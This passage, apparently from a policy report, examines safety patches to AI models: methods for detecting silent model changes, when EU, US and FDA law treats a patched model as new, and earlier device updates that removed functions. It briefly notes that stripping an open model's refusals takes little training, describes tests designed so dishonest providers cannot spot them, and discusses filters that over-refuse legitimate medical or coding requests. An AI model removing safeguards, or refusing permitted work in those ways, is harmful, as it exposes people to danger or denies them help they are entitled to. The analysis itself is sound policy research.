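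The readings fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. To allow for this, the method pools the readings from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference between them, repeating this many times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the two periods did, the model or the equipment running it has probably changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

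For live monitoring, the researchers used the same measure of difference with a deliberately high threshold. They followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosting companies they asked, said they could not share details, while xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

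*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of a model's replies. The team developed it because fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. They set the model to choose its most likely token every time, then look for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the reply still varies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

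If both tokens are equally likely, three attempts at one prompt will all return the same token a quarter of the time. With five prompts, this will happen on all five about once in a thousand checks. The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

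Anyone with a trusted copy of a model can also compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and respond differently to it. The method requires public weights, so it can't be used on Claude or ChatGPT's main models.

Abraham and Bucknall would make behavioural drift a trigger for disclosure. But these detectors can't distinguish a safety patch from a server upgrade or show whether users lost anything. They would probably also miss some of the most important patches. A one-letter prompt gives a cybersecurity classifier nothing to block, so a test that uses one could have missed Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5.

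### When is an altered model a new one?

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes answering this question from a model's behaviour, either by measuring the change in behaviour directly or by estimating it from what the developer did to the model. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the paper, but outside experts wrote it and it does not represent the Commission's position.

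They describe two direct measures. The one they prefer gives each version a capability level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences between versions. If one update lowers a single level by one point and the next lowers another by one, the total distance from the original is two. Small changes in the same direction therefore add up, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a large change into several patches, as long as regulators always compared the latest version with the original model.

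The other direct measure compares answers to individual questions. It uses a statistic called CAPA, which equals 1 when two versions agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. CAPA works with the probabilities that each version assigns to the possible answers, but a simpler statistic on which it builds is enough for the 1,000 prompts above:

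agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Of 1,000 prompts, the old and new versions are both right on 840 and both wrong on 20, so their observed agreement is 0.86. Two unrelated models with 90% and 92% accuracy would agree on 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 of the prompts, or 0.836. Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible, is therefore (0.86 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.15. The patch changed average accuracy by two points, but the two versions' successes and failures overlap little more than those of unrelated models. A capability profile might barely change if the gains and losses fell on questions of similar difficulty.

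Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because a general-purpose model should count as new only if it changes across many tasks. That standard is reasonable for deciding when to repeat broad safety tests, but it suits safety patches badly because a patch may change only what a model tends to do and leave its abilities intact. The researchers recognise this and suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave this for future work. They also don't settle how much of the system around the model to include, so adding a classifier might not count as a change.

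The indirect approach measures a patch by inputs such as computing power, data or money. It takes fewer resources, but someone first has to show that these inputs predict changes in behaviour. The proposal sets out an experiment for each common patching technique. Researchers would apply the technique at several strengths to several models, measure how the capability profiles change, and set a limit only if the strength predicts the change. The proposal also notes that removing a skill is much easier than adding one. A limit based on computing power could therefore miss a patch that uses little of it but removes a great deal of capability.

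Neither approach specifies how much change makes a model new. The researchers argue that no objective threshold exists and that choosing one is a matter of policy and law. Measurement can inform that choice, but the researchers had no data on how many altered models each possible threshold would classify as new. The threshold cannot be zero, because even an unaltered model varies from one run to the next.

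### Did newer GPT models lose their empathy?

Scores for accuracy and refusal don't capture a change in personality. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, many users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini.

A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen scripts, eight about mental health and six about companionship. Each script has ten user messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. The researchers ran every script five times on each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six scales, taking the earlier conversation into account.

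| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six scales | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The newer models were significantly better at recognising a crisis but significantly worse at avoiding unsafe advice. These changes partly cancelled out, so the weighted total did not differ significantly, and a company that tracked only the total would have seen little sign of either change.

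The averages also don't show the most serious failure. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes being in distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in a script about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

Keeman and Keeman suspect that users missed GPT-4o's unpredictability. Its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people may remember a few unusually perceptive ones. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more, and o4-mini's varied the most, though it inspired no comparable campaign.

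The study has other weaknesses. No human clinicians checked the scores, and the judge is a product of the first author's own company. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The researchers also used the API with their own short system prompt instead of ChatGPT, and they tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Paying subscribers may therefore have moved to something quite different from what the study tested.

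The result is decent evidence that the newer models still produce replies an AI judge rates as empathetic, but weaker evidence that users were wrong about what they had lost. Many of the posts Wu collected describe ways of interacting that formed over long use, which a ten-message script with a stranger can't reproduce.

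## When a changed model counts as a new one in law

"Same" can mean alike in qualities, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one and the same thing, which they call numerical identity. Two copies of a novel have the same text but are separate objects. A car with a new engine and new paint has different qualities but is still the same car, with the same registration number and accident history.

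Behavioural tests can show that a patched chatbot acts very differently from the old one, but they can't show whether it is a new one, because a thing can change a great deal and still be the same thing. A car's registration number establishes whether it is the same car, but a deployed model has no equivalent. Copies of its weights run on many machines, the company can replace them all overnight, and the name on the menu may change or stay the same for marketing reasons.

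Lawmakers have to decide when a changed model is still the same model, and the answer depends on each law's purpose. The same update can therefore create a new product under one law but not under another. An authority that supervises a model for as long as people use it has good reason to treat it as one model throughout, whereas one that certifies products as safe has good reason to call a product new once the certificate no longer describes it.

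### The same-lifecycle rule

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a system is an application built around a model. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models inside it are general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale threats to public health, safety or society.

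The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a provider's model counts as new. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle.

Under this rule, GPT-4o remained the same model after the update that made it flatter users and after the rollback that undid it. Two products from the same pre-training run would count as one model even if the provider sold them under different names. If the provider pointed an existing alias at a model from a new run, developers using that alias would be using a new model.

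The Commission's reason is that providers compress their models, merge the weights of several versions and train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

Under this rule, a company's own patches never create a new model, so its duties continue for the model's whole life. It must keep the documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Testing the model at launch doesn't exempt later patches from these duties. The weak point is that the guidelines don't define a key decision, so the company has a good deal of freedom to judge which patches need a thorough check.

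The rule may also affect deadlines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a patched model counts as the same model, an older one presumably keeps the 2027 deadline however much its provider changes it.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind the Court of Justice, which could decide differently when a changed model counts as a new one.

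### The one-third threshold

A different rule applies when someone other than the original provider changes a model. The European Commission treats the outsider as the provider of a modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this happens when

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

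If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, an outsider would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to cross the threshold. If the outsider doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a ratio because training a large model on a given set of examples takes more computing power than training a small one on the same set. A single fixed limit would therefore have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

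The Commission admits that few modifications reach the threshold at present. The small block of numbers that Arif and colleagues propose as a patch would fall far below it. An outsider whose modification does reach it has to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the outsider must notify the Commission and take on the duties that go with that risk.

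The threshold's obvious weakness is that it measures the computing power used to change a model rather than the effect of the change. Someone who downloads a powerful open model can often remove its refusals with very little training, which could greatly increase the systemic risk. This case would fall under the Commission's underlying criterion but below its threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the AI Office could still decide that the person had become a provider, though anyone who had relied on the published figure would have a fair complaint.

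The law can also classify the same change in two ways, depending on who makes it. An original provider that spends half the original computing power on retraining still has the same model, while an outsider who does the same work becomes the provider of a modified one. They are treated differently because the original provider already has duties under the Act, whereas the outsider has none until the law assigns some. The threshold is meant to identify someone to hold responsible, so it is a poor measure of how much a user's experience has changed.

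### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has another test for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. This assessment is separate from conformity in consumer law.

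*Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. Advertising, instructions and technical documents all help establish that purpose, so a provider could alter it partly by advertising the system for a different use.

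A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification. It is slightly broader than the Act's definition of substantial modification because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. It exempts systems that keep learning after release if the provider set the limits of that learning in advance and assessed them.

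Suppose a recruitment tool has been marking people down for gaps in their employment, which is unfair to anyone who has been seriously ill. The vendor patches it so that it refuses to comment on gaps. The patch probably brings the tool closer to the Act's requirements, but improving compliance still literally affects it. If the vendor hadn't planned the patch, the patched tool may count as a new system.

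The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, is more sensible on this point. It treats a changed product as new only if the maker did not foresee the change in its original risk assessment and the change alters the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. The maker then needs to repeat only the tests that the change affects. A regulator could read the AI Act the same way, since its preamble refers to the established meaning of "substantial modification".

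None of this binds anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and education. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the Act's original preamble, a significant change means much the same as a substantial modification. But an older system has probably never had an assessment under the Act, so its vendor can't point to a list of planned changes.

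This gives vendors an unfortunate incentive to leave faults in old tools. A vendor that adds a safety filter to an old recruitment tool in 2028 may bring the whole tool under the Act, which it could avoid by leaving the fault alone. The incentive has limits, because a faulty tool can still break discrimination law or injure someone.

The same Regulation makes some refusals compulsory. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not put an AI system on the EU market if it foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training and content filters among those safeguards. Under the ban, companies are also expected to correct reported misuse. A company that provides an image generator may therefore have no lawful alternative to a patch, whether it calls the result a bug fix or a new product.

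### Criticisms of the high-risk test

The most detailed criticism is in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg. He wrote it for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members, gave the project support or input. Companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, and Schnurr does recommend excluding routine updates from it, but his examples are still persuasive.

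His main objection is that the test needs a starting point, and general-purpose systems don't have one. A company might give all its staff a chatbot that nobody assessed as high-risk. The personnel department begins using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. It isn't clear whether or when the chatbot became a recruitment system. If the provider then patches it, there is no earlier assessment to compare the new version with.

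If a system has already been assessed, its vendor can make later changes without a new assessment if the first one described a wide range of them, but may need a new one even for an ordinary update if it described the product narrowly. The law could therefore treat identical patches to two identical systems differently because of what each vendor wrote years earlier.

Schnurr proposes that official guidance sort changes by the layer at which they happen, with a separate layer for safeguards. This layer covers new settings for input and output filters, replacement guardrails and different safety thresholds. A company therefore couldn't escape the test just by calling its change a safety patch. That seems right, because a badly set filter can make a system less accurate or less fair.

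A change to one system can also affect another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate how risky an operation will be. A separate system monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarm is. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Nobody has tested the alarm system with the recalibrated scores, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has clearly had a substantial modification, although the combination has become less safe.

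A series of small patches raises a similar problem, since none of them may be substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether the updates add up to a substantial modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues reach much the same result by always comparing the latest version with the original. Schnurr worries about the extra paperwork, and also that a strict test would discourage companies from improving their systems. The second worry is more serious for safety patches. He would prefer guidance with worked examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as the EU already has for medical software and has drafted for its Cyber Resilience Act.

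### Liability for injuries in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets out who must pay when a defective product injures someone. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The Directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, whereas in the US the courts decide whether product liability law covers software.

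Under this Directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal data, but not for a product becoming less useful. The programmer who lost debugging help in Fable 5 would get nothing, but someone whose chatbot worsened a psychotic episode might have a claim.

Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect did not exist when they put the product on the market. The Directive removes that defence if the defect comes from something still under the manufacturer's control, such as an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the Directive had covered GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI could not have defended against a claim about the flattering update by proving the original model was safe.

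A company can therefore be liable both for a bad patch and for failing to patch. Under the Directive, however, a better later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, which should make companies a little less afraid that fixing a model will look like an admission.

Whether the patched model is a new product is a separate question. The Directive first adopts any threshold that product-safety law already has, so the AI Act's definition will presumably decide the matter for high-risk systems. Where safety law has no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions:

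- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee this;
- it makes the product riskier, or dangerous in a way that it was not before.

A patch that stops a general chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb may meet the first condition, but the chatbot is still the old product because the patch reduces the risk. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users would have been a much better candidate for a new product, because it changed the model's behaviour in a way OpenAI had not foreseen and made it more dangerous. Under this test, a harmful update is more likely to create a new product than the patch that repairs it.

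A safety patch can create a new hazard by causing over-refusal. A health assistant that suddenly refuses to discuss overdoses may leave someone without advice in an emergency. Fable 5's refusals of rare-disease cases show how large a filter's side effects can be, though a refusal is clearly less dangerous when the user can call a doctor.

DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that a product counts as newly made available when a software update substantially modifies it. This matters mostly because it restarts the time limit on liability for the modified product. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

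If a company launches a chatbot in January 2027 and substantially modifies it in March 2030, liability for the original version would normally end in January 2037, but liability for the modified version would run until March 2040. An ordinary patch would leave the January 2037 date unchanged. Injured people also have a separate three-year limit to sue, which starts when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a patch doesn't restart it.

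The previous directive, from 1985, still covers the versions of ChatGPT and Claude that were on the market before 9 December 2026. A later substantial modification would arguably bring the modified version under the new rules, as would the release of a new model. The same-lifecycle rule doesn't prevent this, because the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act and expressly exclude liability law. A court could therefore treat an updated OpenAI model as a new product even if the AI Office treats it as the same model.

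### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for later changes, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law would then cover the model.

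A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, including the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

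SB 53 requires the same report for a new model and a substantially modified one, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its model is modified rather than new. Disputes will be about whether a change is substantial. The law does not define "substantially", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change qualifies.

That lets each company set its own threshold, which could be high. But outsiders can read the criterion and complain about it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company violates its own framework. This is weaker than a fixed legal test, although it avoids writing a number into law that might be out of date within a year.

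It is also unclear whether a new classifier modifies the model. An engineer would say that it changes only the product around the model. But SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "machine-based system" that produces outputs, so one could argue that the classifier is part of the model.

A changed model should count as new if the developer's earlier risk assessment no longer holds. Making the model's personality less warm would rarely affect that assessment. Loosening its biology filter might, because the model could then help someone make a weapon, even though most users would welcome the change. Users mostly complain when a company adds refusals, but removing them matters more under a law about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's decision to narrow Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 is therefore a more interesting case under SB 53 than the cybersecurity filter that annoyed programmers in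 July.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law and also requires a report for a substantially modified frontier model. Neither state requires approval before a patch goes out, and neither law gives a subscriber a right to the old version or a refund.

### Medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more experience with this problem than any AI regulator, because it has dealt with software updates to medical devices for decades. Most general chatbots aren't medical devices, but software that diagnoses a disease or recommends a treatment can be.

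Many medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change needs a new clearance if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. In 2017 the FDA published guidance to help makers apply this rule to software.

The guidance begins with two ways out. If a change only strengthens the device's cybersecurity and has no other effect, the maker can record its reasoning and release the change. It can do the same if the change only returns the device to the specification of the version that the FDA most recently cleared. Otherwise, the maker has to work through further questions:

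- Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control?
- Does it add or alter a safety control for a situation that could cause significant harm?
- Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the maker will probably need a new clearance.

The exception for returning to specification is the closest legal equivalent to the bug-fix argument, but it is stricter than the version AI companies use. A device maker has to compare the patch with the version the FDA cleared, so it can't rewrite the specification afterwards to make a new requirement look like a repair. The patch must also do nothing beyond restoring the specification, so a filter that restores a specified refusal but also blocks some legitimate questions would not qualify.

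Under the question about safety controls, a patch that adds a new protection against serious harm is more likely to need clearance than one that changes the colour of a button, because more harm could follow if it fails. The FDA wants to know that the new control works and hasn't broken something else. While the agency reviews the new version, patients may go on using the old one or lose the device altogether.

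In 2022, Congress partly solved this problem by letting the FDA approve changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without another submission.

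A company could use such a plan to retrain a filter every month, as long as the filter still caught a stated share of dangerous requests and refused no more than a stated share of harmless ones. The plan would commit the company to a limit on over-refusal before anyone knew which patches it would need. No AI company has to make that commitment for a general chatbot. Such a plan works less well for attacks or types of harm that nobody foresaw, which are the cases companies have had to patch fastest. The AI Act's exception for changes that a provider planned in its first assessment has the same strength and weakness.

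### One refusal patch under every test

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in January 2027 and finds that it sometimes recommends unsafe doses of common medicines. The company trains the model a little further and adds a classifier. The patched chatbot refuses to recommend more than the dose on the label, but it also refuses to answer some harmless questions about children's doses. The company had not planned the change before release.

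Another firm has built a medication adviser on the same model and receives the same patch. The adviser has FDA clearance, and EU law treats it as a high-risk medical device. The table includes the AI Act's high-risk rules on the assumption that they already apply to the adviser and that it has passed its first assessment.

| Test | Purpose | Is the patched version new? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
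| EU AI Act, same-lifecycle rule | Supervise a model throughout its life | No | The company updates its documents and goes on assessing systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, one-third threshold, if an outsider patches a downloaded copy | Decide when an outsider becomes responsible | Almost certainly not, because the extra training is so small | The outsider takes on no duties as a model provider |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification of the adviser | Keep the safety assessment accurate | Probably, if the lost answers affect its accuracy | The adviser needs a new conformity assessment |
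| EU Product Liability Directive, for the chatbot | Decide who pays for injuries, and for how long | Probably not, unless the refusals create a new hazard | The original ten-year period continues, and the company is still liable for a harmful patch |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Inform the public about catastrophic risks | Probably not, depending on the company's published criteria | No new transparency report |
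| FDA rules, for the adviser | Check safety and effectiveness before patients rely on a change | Probably, because the patch adds a control against serious harm and does more than restore the cleared specification | The firm needs a new clearance, unless an authorised plan covers the patch |

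## Earlier safety updates that took functions away

Deciding whether a patched model counts as new doesn't settle who should bear the loss when a safety patch removes something useful. AI companies have faced that question for only a few years, but makers of phones, consoles, cars and treadmills have been removing functions by remote update since at least 2010, and some of their customers have sued.

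### Google's two battery updates

Google launched the Pixel 4a, an inexpensive phone, in August 2020 and stopped supporting it three years later. According to Consumer Action Taskforce's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program*, Google announced one more update on 6 January 2025, to start two days later. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) said the update was meant to improve "the stability of their battery's performance". The update installed automatically, and Google warned that some phones would charge more slowly and run for less time between charges, but it didn't give figures.

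Android Authority's *There is even more to the Google Pixel 4a's horrific battery update* (2025) calculated the lost battery capacity from code that Google published. The phone's batteries contained cells from two suppliers, and the update restricted only one kind, lowering its maximum voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts. Because the phone can't use anything below 3.3 volts, this 11% cut shrank the usable range from 1.15 volts to 0.65. Charge doesn't rise evenly with voltage, however. On the phone's charging curve, 3.95 volts had meant 56% full, so an affected phone lost about 44% of its capacity. The update also halved the maximum charging speed.

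Google offered owners of affected phones a free battery, $50 in cash or $100 towards a new Pixel, and gave them a year to choose. It did not mention overheating. 9to5Google's *Pixel 4a battery update was due to overheating risk* (2025) reported that this became public on 7 March, when Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, published a recall notice. According to the ACCC, the battery could overheat and might cause fires or burns.

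For two months, owners had a reason to resist the update but no clear reason to accept it. Some blocked it, and others reinstalled the old software to get their battery life back. They might have chosen differently if Google had told them about the risk of fire.

The Australian notice relayed Google's advice that owners didn't need to return their phones because the update dealt with the hazard, but added that they might still be entitled to a refund or replacement. On that view, the update could make the phone safe without compensating owners for what it took away.

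Google was much more open about the Pixel 6a. Its *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) announced a mandatory update from 8 July 2025 "to reduce the risk of potential battery overheating". The update's limits apply only to affected phones and start after 400 charge cycles, with a warning at 375. Replacing the battery removes them. For a year, Google again offered a free battery, cash or store credit.

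By then at least five owners had reported fires, and Android Authority's *Google wants you to forget about its Pixel battery issues* (2025) argued that the company probably had to admit the problem. One owner reported a fire after installing the update. If that report is accurate, the software limit was not enough, and Google should have replaced the batteries whether or not owners asked. For the Pixel 7a, whose batteries could swell, Google's *Extended Repair Program for Pixel 7a* (2025) instead offered repairs to eligible owners.

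### Samsung's disabling of the Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's update to the Galaxy Note 7 removed nearly all of the phone's functions. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) covered about 1.9 million phones, including replacements that Samsung had supplied in a recall a month earlier. Samsung had received 96 US reports of overheating batteries, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage.

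Owners could get a refund or another phone. IBTimes UK's *Galaxy Note 7* reported that Samsung also offered a credit of up to $100 to those who chose another Samsung and $25 to those who didn't.

By 9 December 2016, owners had returned more than 93% of the phones, which left at most about 133,000 in use. Samsung (2016) then announced that from 19 December an update would stop the remaining phones from charging and from working as mobile devices. The company said the update was meant to get more people to return them.

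Verizon, the largest American carrier, at first refused to send the update. It told Fortune (2016) that the update could put people at risk if they had no other phone. A subscriber who needed an ambulance over Christmas might well have been safer with a dangerous phone than with none. Verizon sent the update in January.

Companies in other countries handled the same hazard differently. Infopackets' *Samsung Note 7 to be Disabled Remotely* reported that British phones could still charge, but only to 30%, and that carriers in New Zealand agreed to cut the phones off from their networks.

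In August 2017 a Seoul court refused to compensate owners who had sued Samsung, according to SamMobile (2017). The owners had complained about repeated trips to service centres during the recall, not about the disabling update. American owners whose phones stopped working could still get a refund, so they had little reason to sue over the update.

### Apple's slower iPhones

A phone with a worn battery can shut down without warning when its processor needs more power than the battery can deliver. In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update, iOS 10.2.1, that reduced these shutdowns. A month later Apple told reporters that they had fallen by more than 80% on the iPhone 6s and more than 70% on the iPhone 6. It did not explain that the update worked by slowing the processor on phones with weak batteries.

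Owners learned this in December 2017, when John Poole, founder of the company behind the Geekbench speed test, published results showing that many older iPhones had slowed after the update. Apple confirmed the practice two days later and soon apologised. It cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29 for a year, and in March 2018 it let owners turn the slowdown off.

Apple had a decent reason for the update, since most people would rather have a slow phone than one that shuts off during a call. But someone who didn't know why their phone had slowed down might spend several hundred dollars on a replacement when a new battery would have fixed the old one.

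Most of the legal action was about the secrecy. In February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France after the consumer protection agency found that it had not told owners that updates could slow their phones. In November it agreed to pay $113 million to settle an investigation by more than thirty American states, which accused it of hiding the battery problem and the slowdown. It also settled a class action for between $310 million and $500 million, and owners who had filed claims received about $92 each in 2024. Apple denied wrongdoing in the American cases.

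Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018. It objected that Apple had pressed owners to install updates that made their phones worse, without giving them enough information or any way to restore the old performance.

### Sony's removal of "Other OS"

The PlayStation 3 that Sony launched in 2006 could run Linux as well as games, through a feature called "Other OS". In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had used it to reach parts of the console that Sony had locked. Sony then announced in *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (PlayStation Blog, 28 March 2010) that an update on 1 April would remove the feature because of "security concerns".

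Owners could refuse the update, but they then lost access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and could not play new games and films that needed the latest software. People who had bought the console for both Linux and online games had four days to decide which to give up. Sony offered them no compensation in the announcement. According to comments beneath it, Amazon refunded £84, about a fifth of the price, to an owner who cited the EU's rules on faulty goods.

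A California lawsuit over Sony's removal of the PS3's "Other OS" feature lasted eight years. Judge Richard Seeborg called the owners' frustration "genuine and understandable" but dismissed their case, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says OtherOS Removal Was A Bad Business Decision But Not Illegal* (2011). The Ninth Circuit revived part of it in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014), a ruling that does not set a precedent.

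The warranty claims failed. Sony had advertised a ten-year life for the console but had not promised that Linux and online play would both last that long. Its terms also warned that updates might cause "some loss of functionality".

The appeals court allowed the false-advertising claims to proceed. The owners alleged that they had read about the feature on Sony's website and on the box, and had paid more for the console because of it. If so, the court reasoned, Sony's advertising could have misled them, because Sony later made them choose between two things it had sold together. The owners did not have to prove that Sony had planned this. A separate claim that required intent failed because they alleged only that Sony believed it could remove the feature, not that it meant to.

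The Ninth Circuit also allowed the claim that Sony had acted unfairly to proceed, using a test much like the FTC's. At that stage the judges had to assume the owners' account was true, including their allegation that no benefit of the update outweighed the harm. They therefore did not weigh Sony's security reason for the update, and no court did later because the parties settled.

The settlement also shows how hard it is to count the people who lose a function. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the first version in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement Without Prejudice* (2017). Sony had sold about 10 million of the consoles in the US, but only 11,300 people had filed claims. The lawyers replied that few owners had ever cared about Linux, saying that about 40,000 people had not installed the update and that Sony had received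 only 620 inquiries or complaints about it. Gonzalez Rogers noted that they had provided no evidence for these figures.

The judge approved a new version of the settlement in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (Northern District of California, 2018). Sony paid $3.75 million, including $1.25 million for the owners' lawyers, and each owner with a valid claim could receive up to $65. Sony did not admit fault.

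### Peloton's treadmill lock

Peloton sold the Tread+, a $4,295 treadmill, along with a monthly subscription to exercise classes. Owners could run on it without subscribing. In May 2021, after a child had died, Peloton and the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall. The company had received 72 reports that the machine had pulled people, pets or objects under its rear.

Owners could return the treadmill for a full refund. For those who kept it, Peloton released an update that locked the machine unless someone entered a four-digit passcode, so that children couldn't start it. But the lock worked only with a subscription, so owners who had been using the treadmill without one now had to pay $39 a month to keep using it.

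Peloton apologised, waived the fee for three months and later made the lock work without a subscription. It had not needed to charge users to address the hazard. A rule like Article 19's ban on extra charges would have prevented the fee without delaying the lock.

In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of just over $19 million for reasons unrelated to the lock. The CPSC had accused the company of knowing about incidents from December 2018 without reporting them promptly, and of distributing some treadmills after the recall.

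### Recalls by remote update

Under US law, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners, and provide a free remedy. These duties also apply when the repair is a download, so a carmaker can't avoid them by calling it an ordinary update.

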